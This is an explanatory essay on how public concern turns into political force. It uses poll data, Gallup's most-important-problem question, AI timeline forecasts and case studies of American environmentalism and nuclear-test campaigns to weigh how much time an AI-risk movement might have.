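# How fast public concern about AI risk can grow into political force

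## How public concern becomes political force, and how to time it

People worry about AI for many reasons, including job losses, fraud, surveillance and the possibility that humans will lose control of AI systems. Public concern can change what governments and companies do, as it did in the twentieth century over pesticides and nuclear tests, but its effects are uneven and often come late. It can lead to mass protests within months, or show up in opinion polls for decades without producing a law. Speed matters more for AI than for most issues because some forecasters expect AI to outperform top human experts at nearly every task within a year or two.

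Newspaper reports of polls tend to confuse four things. Concern is the share of people who say, when asked, that something worries them or that they want it regulated. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things people think about unprompted or vote on. Mobilization is people acting on a concern by joining groups, marching, donating, petitioning, striking or voting. Political force begins when politicians or companies change what they do because people have mobilized.

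### Concern without consequences

Most Americans change their clocks twice a year, but only 12% of adults favor the practice and about half oppose it, according to AP-NORC's *Few people support the daylight saving time system* (2025), a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. The practice was already unpopular in October 2019, when AP-NORC's *Daylight Saving Time vs Standard Time* found that only 28% wanted to keep changing the clocks. More than 30 states were then considering legislation on the matter, and a US senator had introduced a bill to make daylight saving time permanent, but most of the country was still changing its clocks six years later.

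So the public was mildly concerned all along, but the issue lacked salience. Gallup sorts Americans' answers about the country's problems into more than forty categories, and none covers clock changes. Few people are likely to choose a senator on the issue. The opponents also disagree about the remedy. Made to choose, 56% would take daylight saving time all year and 42% standard time, so a legislator who acts will annoy a large minority and earn little gratitude from the rest.

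An issue that people care about can also stall if those who care most oppose action. The political scientists Alex Kustov and James Dennison, writing for Good Authority (2024), give gun control and legal immigration reform as examples of policies that most Americans support but that fail to become law. They attribute this partly to the "issue public", a small group that cares intensely about one topic, votes on it, writes letters and gives money. Such a minority can prevail over a majority that cares more about other issues.

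Mobilization is a further step. Klandermans and Oegema, two social scientists at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, studied the Dutch peace movement and found four reasons people stay away from a mass demonstration: they don't sympathize with the movement, nobody has tried to recruit them, they lack the motivation, or something prevents them from going. A poll that measures concern provides some evidence about the first reason and almost none about the other three.

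### Gallup's most-important-problem question

Salience is hard to measure because naming an issue in a question brings it to the respondent's mind. In the 1930s, George Gallup developed a question that asks about priorities without naming any issue, as Yeager, Larson and colleagues recount in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (2011). In *Sometimes The Question Is Secondary*, Frankovic dates its current form to 1947: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?"

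Gallup asks its "most important problem" question without offering a list of answers. In the July 2026 round, Gallup (2026) interviewed a random sample of 1,200 adults by telephone and sorted their answers into categories. People may name more than one problem, and that month the percentages added up to 133. The total varies from poll to poll, which makes comparisons across decades slightly less reliable. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2023), in *Gallup's Most Important Problem Data Codebook*, correct for this by dividing each topic's percentage by the poll's total. A topic with 40% in a poll that totals 150% then counts for 40/150, or about 27% of all answers. By the same calculation, the top answer in September 2026, the government and poor leadership, came from 30% of respondents but made up only 23% of answers. Either figure is valid, but a trend line has to use the same one throughout.

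Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table has no separate category for AI. The Metaculus question *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* pairs AI with Gallup's line for "Advancement of computers/technology". That line never rose above 1% between March and September 2026. In a sample of 1,200, 1% is twelve people, so small movements at that level mean nothing. Gallup might also count an answer about AI taking jobs under unemployment.

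The question is a good measure of how problems compete for attention. On September 7, 2001, 39% of Americans named an economic problem. On October 11, a month after the terrorist attacks, 20% did, although the economy had not improved. The question also shows how quickly attention can grow. Mentions of economic problems rose from 31% in December 2007 to 65% in June 2008 and 86% in February 2009, as the financial crisis deepened, then fell to 10% by January 2020.

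It captures importance less well. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argued that the answers mix up two things: how much an issue matters to people, and how badly it is going. Suppose a person gives issue *j* a weight *b*, wants conditions at point *S*, and sees them at point *Q*. Wlezien's score for the issue as an important problem is then

*IP* = *b* × |*S* − *Q*|ˣ

where the exponent *x* allows for large gaps to bother people more than in proportion. The most important problem is whichever issue has the highest score. Take *x* as 1. An issue with a weight of 0.5 and a gap of 1 scores 0.5, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a gap of 4 scores 0.8 and wins, though the person cares about it less than half as much. An issue's showing can therefore change because conditions changed, or because some other issue got better or worse, with nobody caring any more or less about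 it than before. The data fit this. Between 1973 and 2000, Wlezien found, economic answers rose when the economy weakened, and foreign-policy answers rose with Americans' dislike of Russia. Asking about the most important "issue" instead of "problem" does not help much: Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, got strikingly similar answers from both.

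For AI, the more serious limitation is the question's phrase "this country today". In September 2009, Yeager and colleagues randomly gave about 900 Americans one of four versions of the question and counted the first problem each person mentioned.

| The question asked about | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
|---|---|---|
| The most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
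| The most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| The most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| The most serious problem the world will face in future if nobody acts to prevent it | 10% | 25% |

A telephone survey that November gave similar results, with the environment at 2% on the traditional wording and 21% on the last one. In addition, 76% of respondents wanted the federal government to put "a lot" or "a great deal" of effort into such future problems. Many worries about AI also concern worldwide problems that are mostly still to come, so a score near zero on Gallup's question is compatible with a widespread belief that AI will become a grave problem.

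Even so, the low score matters. Legislators have limited time this year and are unlikely to spend it on a problem that people think of only when a pollster mentions the future. The traditional wording is the harsher test and probably closer to ordinary politics, but it can miss firm opinion on a narrow issue. Frankovic, then director of surveys at CBS News, recalled that in 2006 six polling organizations, using six different wordings, found that between 66% and 73% of Americans opposed letting a Dubai-owned company run operations at US ports. Yet the subject never topped the list of national problems.

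The main reason to use Gallup's question is that no other goes back as far in nearly the same words. But the early record is thin. Jones and colleagues list no polls for 1953 or 1955 and only one each for 1954 and 1963, years that matter a good deal for the histories of civil rights and nuclear testing.

### Four dates for each movement

Comparing movements requires reading the same dates off each of them.

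1. First organized warning: the first public appeal that a group takes up and carries forward, whether it began as a book, a petition or a lawsuit. A lone expert's remark does not count.
2. Takeoff: the date at which a movement's numbers begin to multiply within months after slow growth.
3. Peak mobilization: the date of the largest turnout, usually the biggest march or strike.
4. First binding law or treaty: the first that legally compels someone to do at least part of what the movement demanded. Bills, resolutions and voluntary pledges do not stop the clock, or the campaign against clock changes would have won in 2019.

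A movement spent the time between the warning and takeoff on groundwork, and the time from takeoff to the law is how long it needed to get a result as a mass movement. Growth in between can be measured by its doubling time, which is how long a quantity such as the size of the largest march takes to double. If turnout grows from *N*₁ to *N*₂ over a time *t*, the doubling time is *t* × ln 2 / ln(*N*₂/*N*₁). For example, if a movement's largest march grew from 5,000 people to 40,000 in eighteen months, it doubled three times, so its doubling time was six months.

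A law is a late sign of political force, since a company may drop a product or a minister may quietly shelve a plan years before any statute passes. A law that follows a march may also have had other causes. But laws are still useful for measuring timing because they have definite dates, unlike most quiet changes of mind.

How long a movement seems to take depends on when you start counting. The American civil rights movement took 55 years to win the Civil Rights Act of 1964 if you count from the founding of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People in 1909, ten years if you count from the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools, and a little over four if you count from the lunch-counter sit-ins of February 1960. All three figures are correct, so people who want to show that movements are slow or fast can pick the one that suits their argument.

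The timeline for AI concern depends just as much on the chosen starting point. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that pursue purposes their makers did not intend, but public campaigns date mostly from 2023. The concern is 66 years old and overdue if counted from Wiener's warning, but has barely started if counted from the campaigns. The only remedy I know of is to always report the warning and the takeoff separately, and never quote a single "time to success".

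### The window

How much time a movement has depends on when very powerful AI arrives, and forecasts of that date differ widely. On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecast much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they roughly mean that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

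Lifland and colleagues' biggest piece of evidence was a report by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model's forecasts had put the chance of such an acceleration by November below 4%. The various methods in the update forecast that the superhuman researcher would arrive between February 2027 and the middle of 2028.

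Forecasts like these shift. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows how members of the same group moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. Others also reacted to METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected their revisions, including one by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and noted that many skeptics remain.

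The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at prediction) forecast when a commercially available system would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system would have to do so on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

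Different definitions do not explain the gap, because the AI Futures Project's bar, beating top experts at virtually everything, requires if anything more skill, yet its date is still two decades earlier. Timing explains some of the gap, since the panel answered half a year before METR's report. The panel may also have underestimated how fast AI was improving. Experts and superforecasters gave median forecasts of about three and a half hours for the length of software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had already credited an Anthropic model with just over three hours.

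Counting from December 2026, a movement has about thirteen months if the AI Futures Project's more alarming forecast proves right, and more than twenty years if the panel's median does. A campaign that needs a decade from takeoff to its first law would have enough time only in the second case. A movement might also gain itself more time, because the AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development, and political force might bring about such a slowdown.

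### Decades of groundwork, or months after a trigger

Some people think movements need decades of groundwork, including organizations, trained members, sympathetic legislators and bills already drafted. Klandermans and Oegema's finding that some people stay home because nobody tried to recruit them lends this some support, since recruiting takes a network and networks take time to build. Others think a movement can multiply within months of a trigger event, which is a sudden and widely reported event, such as an accident or resignation, that draws many people to an issue at once. Gallup's figures for 2001 and 2008 show public attention shifting that quickly, and Kustov and Dennison judge that events generally influence what the public cares about more than campaign messages do.

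Long groundwork and a sudden trigger can both contribute to a movement's growth, so a movement that organizes for thirty years and then grows tenfold in a summer fits either explanation. The more informative cases are those where a trigger came with little organization behind it, or where a well-built organization waited years for a trigger that never came. If movements with little groundwork still grew and won binding laws, a public campaign on AI that is still small could succeed even on a short timeline. If they drew large protests and then faded, only the groundwork already in place when the trigger comes will count.

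## American environmentalism, 1962 to 1973

The candidates in the 1968 presidential election hardly discussed the environment, according to the Mackinac Center's *Earth Day Thirty Years Later* (2000). By the end of 1970, President Richard Nixon had signed a national environmental law and created an agency to police pollution, millions of people had turned out for Earth Day, and Congress had ordered carmakers to cut most of the pollution from car exhaust. These changes came remarkably quickly after the 1968 election, but they came eight years after the warning in 1962.

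### From *Silent Spring* to the Santa Barbara oil spill

In September 1962 the marine biologist Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, which argued that DDT and other pesticides were building up in soil, water and animals, killing birds and endangering people. It became a best seller and other people took up its cause, so it can serve as the movement's first organized warning. Conservation groups were much older but had mostly campaigned for wilderness and wildlife.

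Historians usually explain the movement by Americans' new affluence, the new hazards of postwar industry and the spread of ecological ideas. Adam Rome points out in *Give Earth a Chance* that these explain why environmentalism came after the Second World War, but not why it became a force in the 1960s. Rome gives part of his answer in *The Prehistory of Earth Day*, a chapter of his book on the event. Liberal Democrats, scientists, middle-class women, young critics of American institutions and conservationists each grew more worried during the 1950s and 1960s, for their own reasons, but did not act together until 1970. Meanwhile their organizations were growing. The Sierra Club, a conservation group founded in 1892, grew from about 15,000 members in 1960 to more than 100,000 by the end of 1970, doubling every three to four years.

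On January 28, 1969, an offshore oil well blew out near Santa Barbara, California, and fouled miles of beaches in front of television cameras. The sociologist Kenneth Hornback, in *Orbits of Opinion* (1974), called the spill the environmental movement's "major precipitant". On June 22 of that year, the polluted Cuyahoga River in Ohio caught fire (American Heritage, *American Environment*).

The small fire on the Cuyahoga River in 1969 became a symbol of pollution in American rivers, although a fire there in 1952 had done far more damage without starting a national movement. The river was much the same in both years, so the stronger response in 1969 must have come mainly from a change in the public that heard about it.

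### Concern rose first, salience later

Hazel Erskine, who reviewed poll results for the journal *Public Opinion Quarterly*, gathered the evidence on that public in "The Polls: Pollution and Its Costs" (1972). Hornback reproduced several of her tables. In the longest series, the Opinion Research Corporation asked people whether, compared with "other parts of the country", air or water pollution in their own area was "very serious, somewhat serious, or not very serious". The middle columns below combine the first two answers. The last column comes from the National Election Studies, a series of academic surveys run from the University of Michigan, and shows the share who named an environmental problem when asked, without prompting, about the country's most important problems.

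| Year | Air pollution serious here | Water pollution serious here | Named the environment unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 28% | 35% | – |
| 1966 | 48% | 49% | 2.0% |
| 1967 | 53% | 52% | – |
| 1968 | 55% | 58% | 1.6% |
| 1970 | 69% | 74% | 16.5% |
| 1972 | – | – | 9.9% |

Concern about air pollution made its biggest jump between May 1965 and November 1966, more than two years before the oil spill, and concern about water pollution rose by 14 points over the same months. The issue was no more salient in 1968 than in 1966. At the end of 1968, more than half of Americans called pollution in their area serious, but fewer than one in fifty mentioned the environment unprompted. The share who did then grew tenfold in about two years, doubling every seven months or slightly longer if the growth was steady.

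A Gallup poll from January 1969, the month of the spill, also showed worry without urgency. After interviewers mentioned claims that pollution, soil erosion and the destruction of wildlife were spoiling the natural surroundings, 51% of people said they were deeply concerned and another 35% somewhat concerned. The wording encouraged those answers, and few politicians' careers, if any, depended on such concern.

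Other poll questions also showed a rise. In 1965 Gallup gave people a list of ten national problems and asked which three the government should attend to most in the next year or two. Only 17% chose "reducing pollution of air and water", which came ninth. Resources for the Future's *Environment an Enduring Concern* reports that in late April 1970, days after Earth Day, 53% chose it and it came second, three points behind crime. The pollster Louis Harris asked people whether they would be "willing to pay $15 a year more in taxes" for a federal program against air pollution. In July 1967, 44% said yes and 46% said no. The split was 54% to 34% by April 1970 and 59% to 34% by June 1971.

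Erskine called all this "a miracle of public opinion". The economist Julian Simon quoted the phrase in *A Dying Planet*, but argued that pollution was no worse in 1970 than in 1965, so newspapers and television must have frightened people. As evidence he cited a 1990 poll in which 84% called pollution a serious and worsening problem for the country but only 42% said the same of their own area, the only place they could judge for themselves.

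The Opinion Research Corporation's results are hard to reconcile with Simon's argument, though, because the question was about people's own areas and the share seeing a serious problem still more than doubled. Most areas cannot be worse than other parts of the country, so the answers are better evidence of alarm than of air quality. Hornback also compared the polls with the space *The New York Times* gave to environmental issues and concluded that public interest had grown before the coverage did. His data are sparse, and the press surely added to public concern in 1969 and 1970, but people were already worried.

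The movement barely registered when Gallup asked people to name the country's most important problem. Gallup first gave pollution its own category in January 1970, and that September it accounted for only 6% of answers. The gap between this figure and that of the National Election Studies is mostly due to method, because the Studies' interviewers asked for several problems, while Gallup asked for one and recorded others only if people volunteered them. Gallup's figure is still the one to compare with later movements, and it means that Congress passed its strictest pollution law in a year when about one American in sixteen named pollution as the country's top problem.

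### Earth Day in seven months

Gaylord Nelson, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, was on a speaking tour about conservation in the summer of 1969 when he thought of copying the teach-ins against the Vietnam War, where students and teachers put aside normal classes to debate the war. He wanted to hold teach-ins on the environment across the country at the same time. Nelson announced the plan in Seattle in September, seven months before the first Earth Day.

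He recruited Pete McCloskey, a Republican congressman from California, to make the effort bipartisan, and Denis Hayes, a 25-year-old who had dropped out of Harvard's school of government after one semester, to run it. Hayes and a small staff opened an office in Washington under the name Environmental Teach-In, Incorporated. Civics for Life's *Earth Day* explains that they chose Wednesday, April 22, because it fell between spring break and final exams and because they thought more students were on campus on Wednesdays. Julian Koenig, an advertising writer, came up with the name "Earth Day". The United Auto Workers union gave money and practical help.

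The Earth Day office let anyone hold an event and decide its program. "It organized itself," Nelson wrote in an account that EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* reprints. Northland College's *7 Fun Facts About the World's Most Sustainable Holiday* reports that organizers first planned for about 40 events, but more than 12,000 took place, with 35,000 speakers. More than 2,000 colleges and about 10,000 schools took part. The Harvard Gazette's *How Earth Day moved environmentalism front and center* (2020) recounts that New York closed Fifth Avenue and Congress shut down because two-thirds of its members were out giving speeches.

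Earth Day in 1970 drew on existing organizations. Colleges, schools, unions and conservation clubs already had rooms, telephones and members, and the antiwar movement had taught students how to run a teach-in. The format also removed most of the usual obstacles to attending, since pupils whose school held an assembly were already in the building.

Earth Day 1970 is famously estimated to have drawn 20 million participants, about a tenth of the US population. The Daily Climate's *Earth Day 1970* calls it "a reported 20 million", and most accounts repeat the number without explaining where it came from. Nobody could have counted the people at all 12,000 events. The United States had only about eight million college students, so even if all of them had taken part, more than half of the total would have had to come from schools and the general public. A fair part of the 20 million must have been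 children at school, whose attendance was a weaker act of protest than joining a march or skipping class, as the climate strikers of 2018 did.

The mailing list may be a better guide to the size of the committed core. Hornback spent three months in late 1970 at Environmental Resources, one of two groups that continued the Earth Day office's work after it closed. The group was sending a questionnaire to all 42,000 people who had been in touch over the previous year. If the figure of 20 million participants is roughly right, that is about one correspondent for every 475 participants.

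### The laws, and the clock

Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act, the era's first big environmental law, on January 1, 1970. It requires federal agencies to study and publish the environmental effects of a major project before proceeding. Earth Day, the era's largest demonstration, came sixteen weeks later, so it cannot have produced the law. The Environmental Protection Agency opened in December 1970. On December 31, Nixon signed the Clean Air Act of 1970, which set national limits on air pollutants and required new cars to emit about 90% less of the main pollutants by the middle of the decade.

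Further measures followed after the Earth Day demonstrations of 1970. The new Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of DDT in 1972, ten years after *Silent Spring*. That October, Congress passed the Clean Water Act over Nixon's veto. The Endangered Species Act followed in December 1973, during an oil embargo that might have distracted legislators from environmental issues.

The four dates for this movement are therefore:

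- First organized warning: September 1962.
- Takeoff: 1969, starting with the Santa Barbara spill in January.
- Peak mobilization: April 22, 1970.
- First binding law: January 1, 1970.

*Silent Spring* warned Americans about pesticides in September 1962, and public concern about the environment took off a little over six years later, with the Santa Barbara oil spill of January 1969. The National Environmental Policy Act became law eleven months after the spill, the Clean Air Act after 23 months, and the Endangered Species Act after almost five years.

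The last of the four dates, that of the January 1970 law, is open to dispute. Congress had passed several weaker pollution laws during the 1960s, and a 1965 act had already authorized federal limits on exhaust from new cars. A strict reading would put the date in 1965, more than three years before the movement took off. The 1970 law is the better choice for timing a mass movement, but the earlier acts help explain why things went so fast afterwards. Congressional committees had been working on pollution for years through what can be called insider advocacy, the pursuit of change through experts and officials without mass support. They already had draft laws and people who understood them when the public became involved.

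Political conditions were also unusually favorable. "It was bipartisan to an extent that would not be fathomable today", Rome told the Harvard Gazette. Nixon thought his 1972 opponent might be Edmund Muskie, the senator who had written much of the earlier pollution legislation, and neither man wanted to look weaker on the issue. Resources for the Future reports that the White House had also noticed the polls.

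The American case partly supports both sides of the argument about groundwork and triggers. The movement grew very fast after the spill, but it drew on a public that had been worried since about 1966, five constituencies that had formed separately, and several years of legislative practice. The case offers little evidence that a trigger would have worked without this groundwork, and the Cuyahoga fire of 1952 is some evidence that it would not have.

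### Did the public lose interest?

In his 1972 essay "Up and Down with Ecology", the economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to most domestic problems rises and falls in a regular pattern of five stages, which he called the issue-attention cycle.

1. In the pre-problem stage, experts and interest groups are alarmed about a bad situation that the public has not yet noticed.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm follow when some dramatic event reveals the problem. People are frightened, but also confident that the country can solve it soon if it tries.
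3. They then realize what significant progress would cost, in money and in changes to arrangements from which many of them benefit.
4. Interest gradually declines. Some people become discouraged, some suppress the thought because it is threatening, and others are bored. By then another issue is usually entering its second stage.
5. In the post-problem stage, the issue sits in what Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

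Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if it hurt only a minority, arose from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful few, and was not exciting enough to hold an audience. He expected concern about the environment to fade more slowly than concern about most other problems, because dirty air is visible and affects nearly everyone.

The first, second and fourth stages fit the record well. The share of National Election Studies respondents naming the environment fell from 16.5% in late 1970 to 9.9% in late 1972. A change in the question's wording may explain some of the drop, but Harris's open question also showed a sharp fall. Resources for the Future found that by 1977 pollution had nearly vanished from the problems people volunteered. Inflation, unemployment and energy had taken its place.

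The third stage fits badly. If the costs had turned people away, they should have become less willing to pay, but they became more willing. The share who preferred higher prices and taxes to more pollution rose from 60% in 1975 to 68% in 1977. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Despite Recession Environment Wins Out Over Resource Shortages* describes two surveys from the summer of 1975 in which the public refused to trade away environmental controls, even in a recession with high unemployment and rising fuel costs. People no longer put the environment first, but they still cared about it, and the share calling air pollution "very serious" rose from 34% in 1973 to 66% in 1976.

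Opposition did not grow much in the first two years either. Hornback measured it on a seven-point scale from forcing industry to stop polluting to letting industry handle the matter in its own way. In 1970, 13.0% placed themselves on industry's side of the midpoint, and in 1972, 12.3% did. He took this group's existence as a sign that the movement never had a national consensus behind it, whereas Sports Illustrated's *Whither the Earth* (1980) recalled an "unprecedented consensus". Both are partly right, because opponents existed from the start but were few, and more than half of those who answered chose the most extreme position against polluters.

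The cycle's lasting effects matter most for a movement that has little time. Downs wrote that problems that have been through the cycle keep a higher level of attention and public effort than before. Peters and Hogwood tested this in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) by classifying 2,071 cases in which federal organizations were created, replaced or abolished between 1933 and 1982. In five policy areas where they could compare the decades before and after a peak, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards. They could not make this comparison for the environment, because its peak fell in the last decade of their data, but they found 22 environmental changes in the 1970s, 11 in the 1960s and none before that.

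They also concluded that federal activity on the environment peaked in the decade after public concern did. Decades are too coarse for this comparison. They place the peak of concern in the 1960s, but in the yearly surveys it came in 1970, on the boundary between the two decades. The dates of the statutes are better evidence that legislation continued after public attention began to fall, because the water pollution law and the Endangered Species Act both passed during the decline.

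Public interest in the environment returned, much as Downs had predicted. The American Prospect's *Great Environmental Awakening* (1992) reports that 80% agreed in a 1989 *New York Times*/CBS poll that environmental standards could not be too high whatever the cost, and that eight in ten Americans called themselves environmentalists in 1991. By January 1996, only 12% listed pollution among their greatest concerns, while 47% listed crime, according to Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion on the Environment*.

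### How the environment became a partisan issue

In 1990, more than 70% of both Republicans and Democrats said the country spent too little on the environment. Over the next twenty years, Republican support fell sharply while Democratic support stayed about the same. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, which researches the future of artificial intelligence, studied this split for lessons that might apply to other movements.

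In *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*, Heninger attributes the partisan split over environmentalism in the United States to particular alliances. During the 1980s, environmentalists and climate scientists drew close to Democrats in Congress, above all Al Gore, without looking for an equally prominent Republican. From 1989, fossil fuel companies organized against climate policy and found partners in conservative think tanks. Heninger does not think a belief in small government explains the split. Ronald Reagan held that belief and still championed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, which the Senate ratified unanimously, and conservative parties in several other countries never turned against environmentalism.

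Two defeats then deepened the partisan divide. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tax on energy, added many exemptions to win votes, and still had to abandon it. Republicans campaigned against the tax and won the House of Representatives in 1994. In 1997 the Senate voted unanimously against any climate treaty that would bind rich countries but not developing ones. The administration signed one anyway, the Kyoto Protocol, but never submitted it for ratification. Surveys before and after the Kyoto debate found no change in overall support for action, because strong Democrats and strong Republicans had moved in opposite directions.

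Heninger counted major environmental laws and amendments in each presidential term since 1945 and found many from the 1960s through the 1980s but far fewer afterwards. The Senate also ratified fewer environmental treaties. It ratified four unanimously in the 1970s and 1980s, but did not ratify four others that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001. Policy came to depend on who was president. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement, Trump left it and Biden rejoined.

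*A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan*, posted on the forum LessWrong, judged Heninger's report flawed enough to reject from an academic conference. The slowdown in the report's count of laws could have causes other than environmentalism becoming partisan. Heninger included amendments because a country needs its first Clean Air Act only once, but lawmaking would naturally slow once the main statutes were in place, with or without a partisan split. Congress also became more divided on nearly everything in the same years. The treaties are stronger evidence, because new ones were still needed.

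In *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger likens the AI safety movement to environmentalism in the 1960s, which was also young, broadly popular and not yet aligned with either party. His main advice is to make allies in both parties early and to stay out of unrelated disputes. The environmental movement took off more than twenty years before the parties split over it, and it won its founding laws in the first five of those years. A new movement may have less time, since the parties are much further apart now than they were in 1970.

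## Campaigns against nuclear weapons, 1954 to 1963 and 1979 to 1984

American environmentalists could get most of what they wanted from Congress, but opponents of nuclear weapons needed a president to negotiate an arms agreement and the Soviet Union to sign it. They built two mass campaigns in the United States during the Cold War. The first, against nuclear testing, won a treaty just under six years after it took off. The second, for a "freeze" on both superpowers' arsenals, grew from a four-page proposal to one of the largest demonstrations in American history in a little over two years, but the two governments never agreed to a freeze.

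### Fallout and the campaign against testing

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that was far more powerful than its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat about 85 miles away. The crew fell ill, and one died that year. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer 1984), a history of American attitudes to nuclear weapons, describes later alarms over radioactive rain that fell on Chicago in 1955 and over strontium-90, which collects in bones, found in wheat and milk in 1959.

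The *Lucky Dragon* incident was an obvious trigger event, but the United States had no large organization ready to use it, and more than three years passed before a mass campaign formed. Scientists who had helped build the atomic bomb had campaigned for controls on it after 1945. The sociologist David Meyer writes in *How to Save the World* that public concern lasted only a few years before people came to fear the Soviet Union more than the bomb.

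Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, made nuclear testing an issue in the 1956 election. That August, President Eisenhower's officials decided to publicize Soviet tests to discredit Soviet support for a test ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Test Ban and the 1956 Election*. Stevenson lost, but several groups took up the cause, so 1956 is a reasonable date for the first organized warning.

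The most important of these groups began with a meeting of 27 people at the Overseas Press Club in New York on June 21, 1957, according to the NYC Nuclear Archive. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, and Clarence Pickett, a Quaker leader, called the meeting. The group named itself the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, and on November 15 it ran an advertisement in *The New York Times* asking all nations to stop testing at once. Thousands of readers wrote in, and some paid to reprint the advertisement in their local papers. In another advertisement the next spring, SANE told readers to write to Eisenhower and to "organize a group" where they lived, according to a *Time* report from the period, "The Atom." By the summer of 1958, the History News Network reports, SANE had 130 chapters and about 25,000 members, more than the Sierra Club had in 1960, 68 years after its founding.

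SANE's leaders wanted respectability more than crowds, though they filled Madison Square Garden with 17,000 people in May 1960. That month, Senator Thomas Dodd charged that communists had infiltrated the group. In response, SANE's board barred communists from membership and announced that it ran a "deliberately autocratic organization". Several directors resigned and the student branch broke away. The wider campaign grew anyway, because people who disliked SANE's caution started their own groups. Women Strike for Peace, which began around Washington in 1961, soon brought out 50,000 women in sixty cities, by Boyer's account.

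Public support for a test ban depended heavily on whether other countries would stop testing too. In April 1957, Gallup asked whether the United States should agree to stop if all other nations, including Russia, did so, and 64% said yes. A year later, Gallup asked whether the United States should stop, without mentioning other countries, and 28% said yes. The Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers' *American Public Supports Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, which reprints both questions, notes that the Soviet Union launched the first satellite between the two polls. That may have hardened opinion, but the wording probably mattered more. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, reviewed more than 500 surveys and found Americans extremely reluctant to take any step that looked one-sided. In late 1959, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all paused their tests, 77% of Americans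 wanted the pause to continue.

### What won the treaty

In the summer of 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US Senate approved the treaty on September 24, eleven months after the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union had nearly gone to war. The crisis is the obvious alternative to the campaign as an explanation for the treaty.

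The timing suggests that the crisis did more than the campaign to bring about the test ban. Negotiators had been trying for a ban since 1958 and had failed throughout the years when the campaign was busiest. The Soviet Union ended the pause in testing in September 1961 and the United States soon followed, so the women who demonstrated that November were protesting against a setback. The campaign does not seem to have been any larger in 1963 than it was that November, but the crisis had since badly frightened both Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

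But public opinion had helped to start the negotiations and keep them going. The National Security Archive, which published the American documents on the talks, says the US position reflected concerns about world opinion, pressure from allies, the state of the Soviet weapons program and the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. The treaty also addressed the public's fear of fallout, because it banned the tests that spread it and allowed underground tests. But underground tests may also have been left out because they were the hardest to verify and the two sides could not agree on inspections.

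The protests, the talks and the missile crisis probably all contributed to the test ban. Years of protest had made fallout a political problem and testing an embarrassment. The talks had produced drafts and people who understood them, much as congressional committees had done for pollution by 1970. The missile crisis then gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to settle quickly. Cousins, the campaign's founder, carried messages between the two leaders in the months before the agreement, so he contributed through insider advocacy as well as public protest.

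Few Americans were paying close attention by the end. In August 1963, 61% told Gallup that the Senate should approve the test ban treaty, 18% were against and 21% had no opinion. *Public Opinion and the Test Ban Treaty* (Terchek, 1970) cites a survey in which about 13% opposed the treaty, but 22% of men and 47% of women had no opinion or had not heard of it.

The treaty achieved much less than the campaigners had hoped. It was a gain for public health, but it made underground testing routine, as the National Security Archive points out. Boyer notes that the United States conducted more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five before. That comparison is a little unfair, because the earlier period includes the testing pause of almost three years, but the arms race plainly continued.

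### The freeze goes from proposal to ballot

By the mid-1970s hardly anyone was marching about nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, had been giving talks to the remaining peace groups since 1975. Several of them wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons unilaterally. At a meeting in December 1979 she urged them to demand that both superpowers stop. If they did, she later told the historian Lawrence Wittner, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you." She then drafted the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, and her institute and three peace groups published it in April 1980. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and aircraft built to carry them.

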